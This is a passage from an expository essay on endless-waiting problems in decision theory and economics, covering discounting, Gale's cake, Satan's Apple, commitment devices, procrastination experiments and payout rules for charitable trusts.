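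The limit on rewards matters more than the kind of discounting. Under the two-rates rule, even a geometric discounter waits forever if the reward always grows faster than the discount rate.

No other discounting scheme avoids this. For any set of weights, we can divide each reward in the waiting problem by the weight of its date. The discounted values are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so the agent always does better by waiting longer. For γ = 0.9, the new rewards are 0.50, 0.74, 0.93 and 1.10, and they eventually grow by about 11% per step. With quadratic weights, a reward that grows with the square of the agent's age has the same effect. Discounting protects an agent from waiting forever only if its designers know how fast its rewards can grow.

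### Is it right to discount?

An owner who discounts their own future pleasure from a bottle of wine harms nobody else, but a government that discounts future well-being gives less weight to people who live later. At 3% a year, one person's well-being today counts as much as that of about 400 people living 200 years from now.

In a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and said it came merely from "the weakness of the imagination", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019). The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already argued that the date at which someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness.

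Ramsey doesn't seem to have followed this rule himself. *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (Dasgupta, 2023) discusses an earlier after-dinner talk in which Ramsey seems to contradict his paper. Dasgupta accepts the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey meant his personal discount rate in the talk and society's rate in the paper.

Sidgwick allowed one exception, which is also the best reply to Ramsey. The effects of an action on later people are less certain, and those people may never exist. If civilization has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, a benefit in 200 years should get 82% of the weight of a benefit today. This doesn't treat anyone's happiness as less valuable, and it is still geometric discounting. But it supports only a low rate. At 3% a year, the same benefit would get a weight of 0.25%.

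Even a low discount rate ends the wait in the simple problem. For example, a constant 0.1% risk of death per step is enough, which gives γ = 0.999. But the wait may never end if the risk keeps shrinking. Suppose the risk of death is 10% in the first step and halves each step after that. Waiting one step raises the reward by 33% at first, then by 12.5% and then by 6.7%, which always more than makes up for the risk. The agent therefore waits forever, and it has an 81% chance of living forever and getting nothing.

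A slower decline in the risk does not cause this problem. Quadratic weights match the survival chances of an agent whose risk of death per step at age k is 2/(k + 2), which falls from 67% at age 1 to 2% at age 98.

Economists have also defended discounting as fair to the present. Because savings grow when invested, maximizing the undiscounted sum of well-being over all generations can require early generations to give up a great deal for later, richer ones. But later generations aren't always richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models from 1974 in which production depends on an exhaustible resource. In these models, any positive discount rate on well-being leads consumption to decline eventually to zero, while without discounting it can grow forever.

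If the worry is that some generations sacrifice too much, giving extra weight to whoever is worse off seems better than discounting, because a discount rate favors early generations even when they are richer.

### Doing without a discount

The mathematician David Gale's cake problem tests what happens without discounting. Infinitely many generations inherit one cake, which never spoils and never grows. Each extra bite adds less to a generation's well-being than the one before. Suppose a generation that eats a fraction c of the cake gets well-being of c/(1 + c). If the first n generations share the cake equally, each gets 1/(n + 1), and the total is

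n/(n + 1)

These are the same numbers as in the waiting problem. Including one more generation always raises the total. But if all the generations shared the cake equally, each would get nothing, which is the worst possible result. So there is no best way to divide the cake.

Ramsey avoided discounting in his own problem by assuming that well-being has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and looking for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. In a growing economy, the shortfall can shrink fast enough for the total to be finite. With the cake, consumption has to fall towards zero, so the shortfall doesn't shrink towards zero and its total is infinite under every plan.

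The *overtaking criterion* compares two plans up to the same date, then keeps moving that date later. A plan is better if it is ahead at every date from some point on. According to HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*, Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi proposed the criterion in 1965, and Gale later refined it.

The overtaking criterion can rank many plans with infinite totals. It ranks one unit per step forever above half a unit per step forever, because the running total is higher at every date. But some plans keep overtaking each other. Suppose plan A yields 1 in the first step and 2 in every later odd step, while plan B yields 2 in every even step. A is ahead by 1 after each odd step and behind by 1 after each even step, so the criterion can't rank them. *Sustainable Development* (2013) describes both the overtaking criterion and Ramsey's as seriously incomplete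 for this kind of reason.

With the cake, the criterion ranks equal shares for eleven generations above equal shares for ten, because the eleven-generation plan is ahead from the eleventh generation on, by 11/12 to 10/11. The criterion also ranks both plans above leaving the cake uneaten. But as with the choice of a lifespan, there is no best plan for it to identify.

Ranking plans by their average reward over an infinite life is even less helpful. Hutter notes that changing any finite number of steps does not affect this average, so an agent could waste its first million steps and still count as optimal.

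The economist Tjalling Koopmans found a case in which a society would keep waiting. In his growth model, a society can save now in order to consume a great deal later. If the population grows and every person counts equally, the later consumption is worth more the longer it is postponed, because more people enjoy it. In the limit, the society saves everything and postpones the consumption forever. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge" (quoted in Shiell (2005), *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*).

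A best path exists in the same model if each generation counts equally, whatever its size. Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, found that zero is then the lowest discount rate that allows a best path. Counting people instead of generations has the same effect as a negative discount rate, so if the population grows by 1% a year, society needs a discount rate of at least 1% to offset that growth.

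Shiell proposes ruling out any path on which consumption per person ever falls, instead of discounting. This excludes a feast, because leaner years would have to follow it, so there is no longer any point in saving for one. The best path then builds up capital until consumption reaches the highest level the economy can maintain. This ends the wait by forbidding some plans that would make the total larger.

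### What discounting costs

An agent that discounts geometrically may learn too little. Suppose it can use one of two slot machines in each step. The first always pays 0.5. There is a 5% chance that the second always pays 1, and otherwise it never pays anything. A single try would reveal which is true, but on average it would earn 0.45 less than using the first machine. With γ = 0.9, the 5% chance of earning an extra 0.5 in every later step is worth only 0.225, so the agent never tries the second machine, however long it runs.

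With γ = 0.95 the agent would try the second machine, but any factor below 1 leads to the same problem when the machine's chance of being good is low enough. With γ = 0.999, the agent ignores the machine if that chance is below 0.1%. A geometric discounter may stay with the wrong machine forever, so its losses can grow in proportion to time. Lattimore and Hutter contrast this with other learning methods, whose losses grow only with the logarithm of time.

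Quadratic discounting does better here because the agent's horizon grows with age. With quadratic weights, the same agent would ignore the second machine while young and try it at age 36. But it is very impatient at the start, when it took the smallest possible reward in the waiting problem.

Discounting also makes an agent neglect large gains if they are far enough away. With γ = 0.9, a reward of a million in 200 steps is worth less than 0.001 today. In economic models, this can stop all investment. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) finds that very patient agents build up capital to its highest level and then keep consumption steady. Above one threshold of impatience, capital and consumption decline, and above a second one, investment stops and the economy quickly uses up its capital.

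Discounting gives Gale's cake a best division too, but not a very fair one. With γ = 0.9 per generation and the same measure of well-being as before, the best division gives the first generation 33% of the cake, the second 26%, the sixth 2%, and every later generation nothing. Raising γ to 0.999 spreads the cake over 63 generations, but later generations still get nothing.

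## Commitments that end the wait

An agent that would rather not discount can instead try to bind itself to a plan. A *commitment* is a step taken now that fixes what one does later or makes it harder to change. A seller can commit by promising buyers refunds if it later cuts the price, and the owner of the ever-improving wine could commit by giving the bottle to a friend with instructions to open it in year 100.

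### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues use the puzzle of *Satan's Apple* to show what commitment can do. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) gives a version with numbers. Satan offers Eve half of an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, speeding up so that he makes infinitely many offers within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to Eve. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

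| Eve's plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Refuse every piece | 0 |
| Take the first piece only | 0.5 |
| Take the first 10 pieces | 0.999 |
| Take the first 20 pieces | 0.999999 |
| Take every piece | −9 |

Satan tells Eve to think about one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the others, one more won't get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have this piece too. So whatever else she does, she is better off taking it. The same is true of every piece, so Eve takes them all.

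Arntzenius and colleagues say that Satan's argument fails if Eve chooses all her pieces at once. The argument relies on the rule that an option should be chosen if it is better whatever else is chosen, which works in finite cases. Suppose a person is dressing for a party, and one pair of green trousers looks better than any other pair whatever else they wear. If there are finitely many outfits, one of them must be the best, and it must include the green trousers. Eve has infinitely many plans and no best one, so the rule doesn't apply. She should take some large finite number of pieces.

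If Eve decides piece by piece, what she should do depends on how much control she has over her later choices. If she can bind herself irrevocably, she can commit to taking the first ten pieces and no more, which puts her in the same position as if she had made all her choices at once. If she believes that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, she should refuse it.

The hard case is an Eve who can't bind herself and is sure that her present choice won't influence later ones. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, she is rationally required to take every piece, even though this gets her expelled. A plan to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help, because she could still change her mind, and the next piece would still be worth taking.

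To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so accepting piece 37 can only help her. Every adviser reasons this way, so they accept every piece and together ruin her. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

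Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to distort what he wanted. Eve needs to bind herself just as much, even though she wants the same things throughout and makes no mistake about the facts.

### How firm a commitment has to be

A commitment that almost always holds may still not save Eve from expulsion. Suppose she binds herself to refuse everything after the tenth piece, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later offer anyway. She has a 90% chance of refusing all of the next million offers, but over infinitely many offers she is certain to accept infinitely often and so be expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues credit this point to the philosopher Jamie Dreier.

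Her commitment would work if it became firmer with time. If the chance of a slip were 10% at the first offer and halved at each later offer, the chances would add up to 20%. She would then have at least an 80% chance of never slipping, and practically no chance of slipping infinitely often.

Endless small chances of a mistake ruin Eve, who has to refuse almost every offer, but they help the owner of the wine, who has to act only once. Suppose the wine's quality in year k is (k − 1)/k and the owner always decides to wait, but each year there is a 0.1% chance that they open the bottle by accident. They are then certain to drink it some day, after 1,000 years on average, and its average quality will be 0.993.

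Real agents face finitely many choices, so they can usually make do with imperfect commitments. If Satan made only a million offers after the tenth piece and Eve broke her commitment once or twice, she would just get a little more apple.

### The agent's fault or the theory's?

Arntzenius and colleagues blame Eve's ruin on her inability to bind herself, not on *standard decision theory*, which tells her to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Their argument assumes that if a theory gives a bad result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. Meacham calls this assumption the *Binding Principle*.

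Meacham objects that this principle would also change debates that have nothing to do with infinity, such as the one about *Newcomb's problem*. A person can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that contains 1,000 dollars. A nearly perfect predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both. In *causal decision theory*, only an action's effects matter. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so the theory recommends taking both. In *evidential decision theory*, what an action is a sign of also matters, and the theory recommends taking only the closed box. People who follow this recommendation usually leave with much more money.

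Defenders of causal decision theory reply that evidential decision theory does worse in other cases. In one, a person bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each game, an infallible predictor tells the person whether they will win their bet. A follower of evidential decision theory always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less. They can expect to lose $7 over the ten games, while a follower of causal decision theory, who always bets on the Yankees, can expect to win $7.

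An evidential decision theorist who could bind themselves in advance would also bet on the Yankees, so the Binding Principle removes this case from the debate. Newcomb's problem remains, because the predictor may have acted before the person was born, too early for any commitment to change the prediction. The principle was meant to protect standard theory from the case of the infinitely divided apple, but it also gives evidential decision theory an advantage in a dispute about ordinary bets.

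The principle would also allow a strange kind of delay. In a puzzle that Meacham takes from the philosopher Reed Richter, a man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each. Death is waiting in whichever city the man was reliably predicted to go to. Each step towards Aleppo makes it seem more likely that Death is there, so under causal decision theory he should turn around, and then turn around again. He has five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. He wanders for four hours, hungry and thirsty, and then hurries to the nearer city. He could have foreseen this and spent those four hours in a tavern.

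Meacham thinks the theory can't be defended by pointing out that binding would help such people. Knowing everything would help them too, but nobody excuses bad advice just because it wouldn't harm someone who knew everything. An agent's limits excuse a theory only if no other theory could do better for an agent with the same limits.

Under Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do, judged by its original beliefs and preferences. Eve can then stop after ten pieces even if she has no power to bind herself. But Meacham admits that some of the theory's advice is bad. An alcoholic who enjoys the company at a bar would do best to go there and not drink, so according to the theory she should go, even if she expects to start drinking once she arrives. This is a serious fault for someone who is likely to break their plans.

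The philosophers Paul Bartha, John Barker and Alan Hájek draw a different lesson from Eve's case, which Kowalczyk (2020) discusses in *Persons, Populations, and Value*. Eve prefers one piece to none, two to one, and so on, but the plans approach taking the whole apple, which she likes less than taking nothing. Her preferences form a loop, as if she preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Philosophers often call that kind of loop irrational because a trader could exploit it by charging the person for a series of swaps that ends where it began. This argument is called a *money pump*. Bartha and his coauthors suggest that Eve is just as easy to exploit although her preferences seem reasonable, so money pumps don't prove irrationality.

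Kowalczyk thinks this goes too far, and separates two versions of the story. In one, Eve is suddenly removed from Eden at the end if she has accepted everything, so the results of taking more and more pieces don't approach the result of taking them all. Like the owner of the wine, she is in trouble because her list of options has no best one.

In the other version, each piece shortens Eve's remaining time in Eden. After the first she can stay for half an hour, after the second for a quarter of an hour, and so on down to zero, with no sudden jump. Here Kowalczyk is willing to blame Eve's preferences. Eve would give up almost any amount of time in Eden for the thinnest slice of apple, and almost any amount of apple for a moment in Eden. This seems right insofar as people rarely want anything so absolutely, but blaming her preferences doesn't resolve the first version or the choice of when to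 stop.

In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Bales also defends causal decision theory against arguments from bad results. One possible defense is that Eve, like the player who names a number, could always have done better, but a theory that leads her to −9 fails much worse than one that lets her stop at 0.999.

### Whether a plan gives a reason to stop

Suppose Eve decides to stop after ten pieces, but nothing physically holds her to it. Arntzenius and colleagues think her decision gives her no reason to refuse the eleventh. In their view, people face one decision at a time, and someone who makes each decision rationally has done nothing wrong. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* describes strong arguments on both sides of whether rationality has rules for whole series of choices.

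The philosophers Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman hold that a plan can change what it is rational to do, an idea called *resolute choice*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) compares their views using Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device that gives him an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he can move up one setting and receive 10,000 dollars, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so moving up always looks like free money. After a thousand weeks he has 10 million dollars and is in agony, and he would gladly give it all back.

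Bratman advises choosing a setting in advance and considering how one will later feel about having changed the plan. If a slightly better offer is enough to make the man revise his plan this week, it will be enough next week too, and he will regret the result. Bratman therefore thinks a rational person sticks to the plan.

McClennen and Gauthier go further, arguing that a rational person follows whichever way of making decisions serves them best overall, even when a single step goes against their interests. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, whether or not they go on to drink. A person who knows they won't drink can't intend to, so they don't get the money. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that the person should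 form the plan and then drink the toxin. Most philosophers agree that the self-torturer should stop somewhere, but many find it absurd to drink a toxin for nothing.

The wine falls between these cases. As with the toxin, an owner who keeps to a plan to drink it in year 100 passes up a real but tiny gain. But an owner who breaks the plan for such a small gain can expect to break the next one too, and may never drink the wine. If the owner believes this, they have a reason to drink in year 100 that even Arntzenius and colleagues would accept, because that choice affects later ones. The two sides disagree only about an agent who is sure that breaking the plan once would not affect their later choices.

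Even a loose intention is sometimes enough to end the wait. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he happens to say "0" forever. Like the agent with the button, he never does something he could have done at any time without giving anything up. If intending to say "1" gave him an independent one-in-a-million chance of saying it on each occasion, he would be certain to win, so he doesn't need an unbreakable commitment.

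Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that people need a plan with a date. In their example, someone takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. One more second never prevents them from finishing the memo, but enough seconds will. According to the encyclopedia's account, Tenenbaum and Raffman think the person only needs to stop at some acceptable point, whether or not they chose it beforehand. This works for people who do stop, but it offers little to someone who has noticed that they keep browsing too long.

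*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) looks for ways to put McClennen's idea into practice by treating a person's present and future selves as partners who have to cooperate. Later selves can rule out certain decisions or agree to follow earlier selves' recommendations up to a point. The drawback is that the person can no longer find a plan just by working backwards from the last decision, the usual shortcut for problems with many steps.

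### Which device ends which wait

People who don't trust their own resolve can change their circumstances instead. The table shows how some common devices work against three kinds of endless waiting. The payout rule requires an agent to take part of the reward in every period, so it is useful only if the reward can be divided.

| Device | A wine that always improves | A task put off because of present bias | A button left to trusted successors |
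|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The owner drinks it on the last day | The agent acts by the last day, often in a rush | The last self presses it |
| Threshold fixed in advance | Works if something holds the owner to it | The agent may still wait a day after reaching it | Works if it names the self who must press |
| Payout rule | A glass every year | Works for tasks that come in parts | Doesn't apply to a single press |
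| Penalty for each period of delay | Works once the penalty exceeds the yearly gain | Works if it outweighs the apparent saving | Breaks the tie between now and later |
| Handing the decision over | Works if the other person will drink it | Works if acting costs the other person little | Fails if the other also relies on successors |

A small penalty can be enough to end the delay. The naive agent described earlier put off a task costing 100 because waiting a day seemed to save 10 and lose 9. A fine of just over 1 for each day of delay, due the same day, would make it act at once. A fine due later would need to be slightly above 1.11, because the agent would give it only 90% of its weight.

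A penalty for waiting also determines when to drink the wine whose quality is (k − 1)/k. If the penalty is 0.0001 units a year, the owner should drink in year 100, because waiting until year 101 would improve the wine by slightly less than that. But if the wine gains a whole unit every year, the owner will wait forever under any penalty below one unit a year.

A step that is easy to take well ahead of time can overcome present bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a worker who keeps spending money they meant to save for retirement. The worker signs up for automatic deposits that start in a month, with a month's notice to cancel and a large penalty for withdrawals. On the day they sign, both the sacrifice and the benefit are in the future, so present bias gives them no reason to refuse. Once the deposits begin, the worker saves without having to do anything more.

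To choose such a device well, people need to know how biased they are. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) models commitment as removing options from a network of possible steps before the agent sets out. It shows that if an agent overestimates how much extra weight it gives to immediate costs, and believes the factor is 1.5, its total cost is at most 1.5 times that of the cheapest route. If it underestimates its bias, it can do as badly as a naive agent, whose costs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. An agent that is unsure how biased it is should therefore err towards overestimating.

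Handing the decision to someone else helps only if that person doesn't have the same problem. In Satan's Apple, Eve does as badly with infinitely many advisers as she does alone, but a single adviser in charge of the whole apple could stop after ten pieces.

Every commitment also risks giving up option value. For the widget firm, waiting was worth 386 dollars because the firm could still drop its plan. A contract to build next year whatever happened would reduce that to 273 dollars, less than the 300 dollars from building immediately. A contract to build next year only if the price rises would keep the full 386 dollars. An agent that may learn something useful while it waits should therefore commit to a stopping rule rather than a date.

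### Do deadlines help people?

A deadline can also stop people from waiting for a better moment. Hyndman and Bisin (2020), in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, model someone who waits for an easy day to do a task before a deadline. In the earlier example of such a task, a person with four days and no present bias needs 25.8 units of effort on average. With only two days, they need 37.5, so an earlier deadline just makes their work harder.

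In the same model, sophisticated agents with present bias behave like time-consistent agents who get a smaller reward, so they hold out for an easier day than they should. A larger reward could correct this without reducing the number of days they have to act.

The best-known experiments on the subject are in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). The working paper reports that people were willing to set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them, but that these helped less than some deadlines set by others. In Study 2, participants had several tasks to complete. Some were given evenly spaced deadlines, one for each task. Others chose their own deadlines, and a third group had a single deadline for everything on the last day. The paper reports that those given evenly spaced deadlines performed best.

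This result now carries little weight. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2026) repeated Study 2 with adults enrolled at a large American public university. Changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance, and evenly spaced deadlines didn't stand out from the others.

The original data are also in doubt. In August 2026, Ariely wrote in *An Update* that he had recently learned of serious anomalies in them, and that he couldn't resolve the questions this raised with the records he still had. Later that month, the research blog Data Colada, in *Artificial Deadlines* (2026), reported evidence of fraud in the study. Wertenbroch's published reply cites other experiments on commitment, including one on savings accounts in the Philippines and one on contracts for people who want to quit smoking. Those experiments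 may be good evidence for other commitment devices, but they don't make the evidence for spaced deadlines any more reliable.

*Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020) provides better evidence. According to an earlier conference summary, students had to do several tasks at home, in the course of their normal lives, before a fixed final deadline, and were paid after completing each one. Many students wanted to set themselves earlier deadlines, but deadlines didn't increase the share of tasks they completed.

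Many of these students were present-biased. They procrastinated when they had one task but controlled themselves when they had several. A series of tasks may help by giving people a routine or by showing them early that they are falling behind. Because everyone had a final deadline, the experiment doesn't test whether having a deadline is better than having none. It does suggest that wanting a commitment is a poor guide to whether it will help.

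### A fund that grows faster than its trustees discount

Charities with money to invest must decide whether to give now or later, and for some, waiting can look better every year. Arntzenius and colleagues mention a realistic variant of their puzzles from a 1995 paper by the philosopher Cliff Landesman on when to end a charitable trust.

Suppose a fund has 1 million dollars and earns 5% a year above inflation, its trustees discount future benefits at 1% a year, and a dollar does the same amount of good whenever they spend it. Waiting 50 years to spend everything is then worth 7.4 million dollars today, and waiting 100 years is worth 54.6 million. Each generation of trustees has the same reason to leave the money to the next, and if they all do, the fund never helps anyone.

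The economist Philip Trammell has argued for *patient philanthropy*, in which donors who care about the future more than most people do invest much of their money and give it away later. Interest rates partly reflect how impatient other people are, so patient donors earn more interest than they need to make waiting worthwhile.

Benjamin Franklin tried something similar. When he died in 1790, he left 1,000 pounds each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young tradesmen at interest. The cities could spend part of the money after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990, Boston's fund held more than 4 million dollars and Philadelphia's about 2 million. Because Franklin's will set the dates, no trustee had to decide when to end the wait. But the dates didn't guarantee the return, as the gap between the two funds shows, and neither city could spend the money sooner, even if it badly needed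 to.

The most common argument for giving sooner is that the fund may not last. A government may seize it, or the trustees may lose it through fraud or bad investments. In the example, a known hazard rate above 4% a year would make it best to spend everything now. But if the rate is uncertain, waiting can be better even when the average is above 4%. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, which averages 5%. A gift in 12 years is then worth 5% less than a gift today, but a gift in 50 years is worth 43% more. A fund that survives that long probably had the lower rate all along, so its trustees have good reason to keep waiting.

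Another argument is *value drift*, the risk that later trustees will use the money for purposes the founder wouldn't have cared about. If those purposes were worthless, drift would work like any other hazard. But if there is a 1% chance each year that the trustees switch permanently to a cause that does half as much good, waiting 100 years is still worth 37.3 million dollars. Drift of this kind can reduce the value of waiting by half at most, so it can't end the wait for a fund whose value keeps growing.

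The growth can't continue forever. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, a fund that starts with a million dollars and grows by 5% a year would be as large as the economy in a little over 600 years. Its return would have to fall before then. This rules out an endless wait, but not one of several centuries.

A stronger reason to give some of the money now is that a charity usually puts its first dollars to the best use. If each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good, the best plan is to spend a fixed share of the fund every year, equal to the total discount rate, including any hazard. At a rate of 1%, the trustees spend about 10,000 dollars in the first year and the fund keeps growing by 4%. At 0.1%, they spend about 1,000. But if they don't discount and face no hazard, following this rule means never spending anything, which is the worst possible plan. So diminishing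 returns spread the giving over time, but the trustees still need a discount rate or a commitment.

The law also imposes commitments. In England and Wales, new charitable trusts can usually save their income for only 21 years and then have to spend it. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investments each year. The next table applies several rules to the $1 million fund, again assuming that a dollar always does the same amount of good. The last column adds a hazard rate of 5% a year.

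| Rule | Value today, no hazard | Value today, 5% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Spend everything now | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Pay out 10% a year | 1.7 million | 0.91 million |
| Pay out 5% a year | 5.0 million | 0.83 million |
| Pay out 4.5% a year | 9.0 million | 0.82 million |
| Spend everything in 100 years | 54.6 million | 0.37 million |
| Never spend | 0 | 0 |

Trustees who don't know the hazard could reasonably choose a rule of paying out 5% a year. If the fund is safe, this is worth five times as much as spending everything now, and if the hazard is high, it loses only 17%. The payouts also give trustees evidence about which projects work, which they wouldn't get if the fund spent nothing for a century.

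The rule still doesn't tell them which percentage to choose. In a safe fund, a 4.5% payout is better than 5%, and 4.1% is better still, with a total of 41 million dollars. The total grows without limit as the payout falls towards 4%. A founder can make any of these figures binding in the trust deed, but needs some other basis for choosing one, such as an estimate of how long such funds survive.
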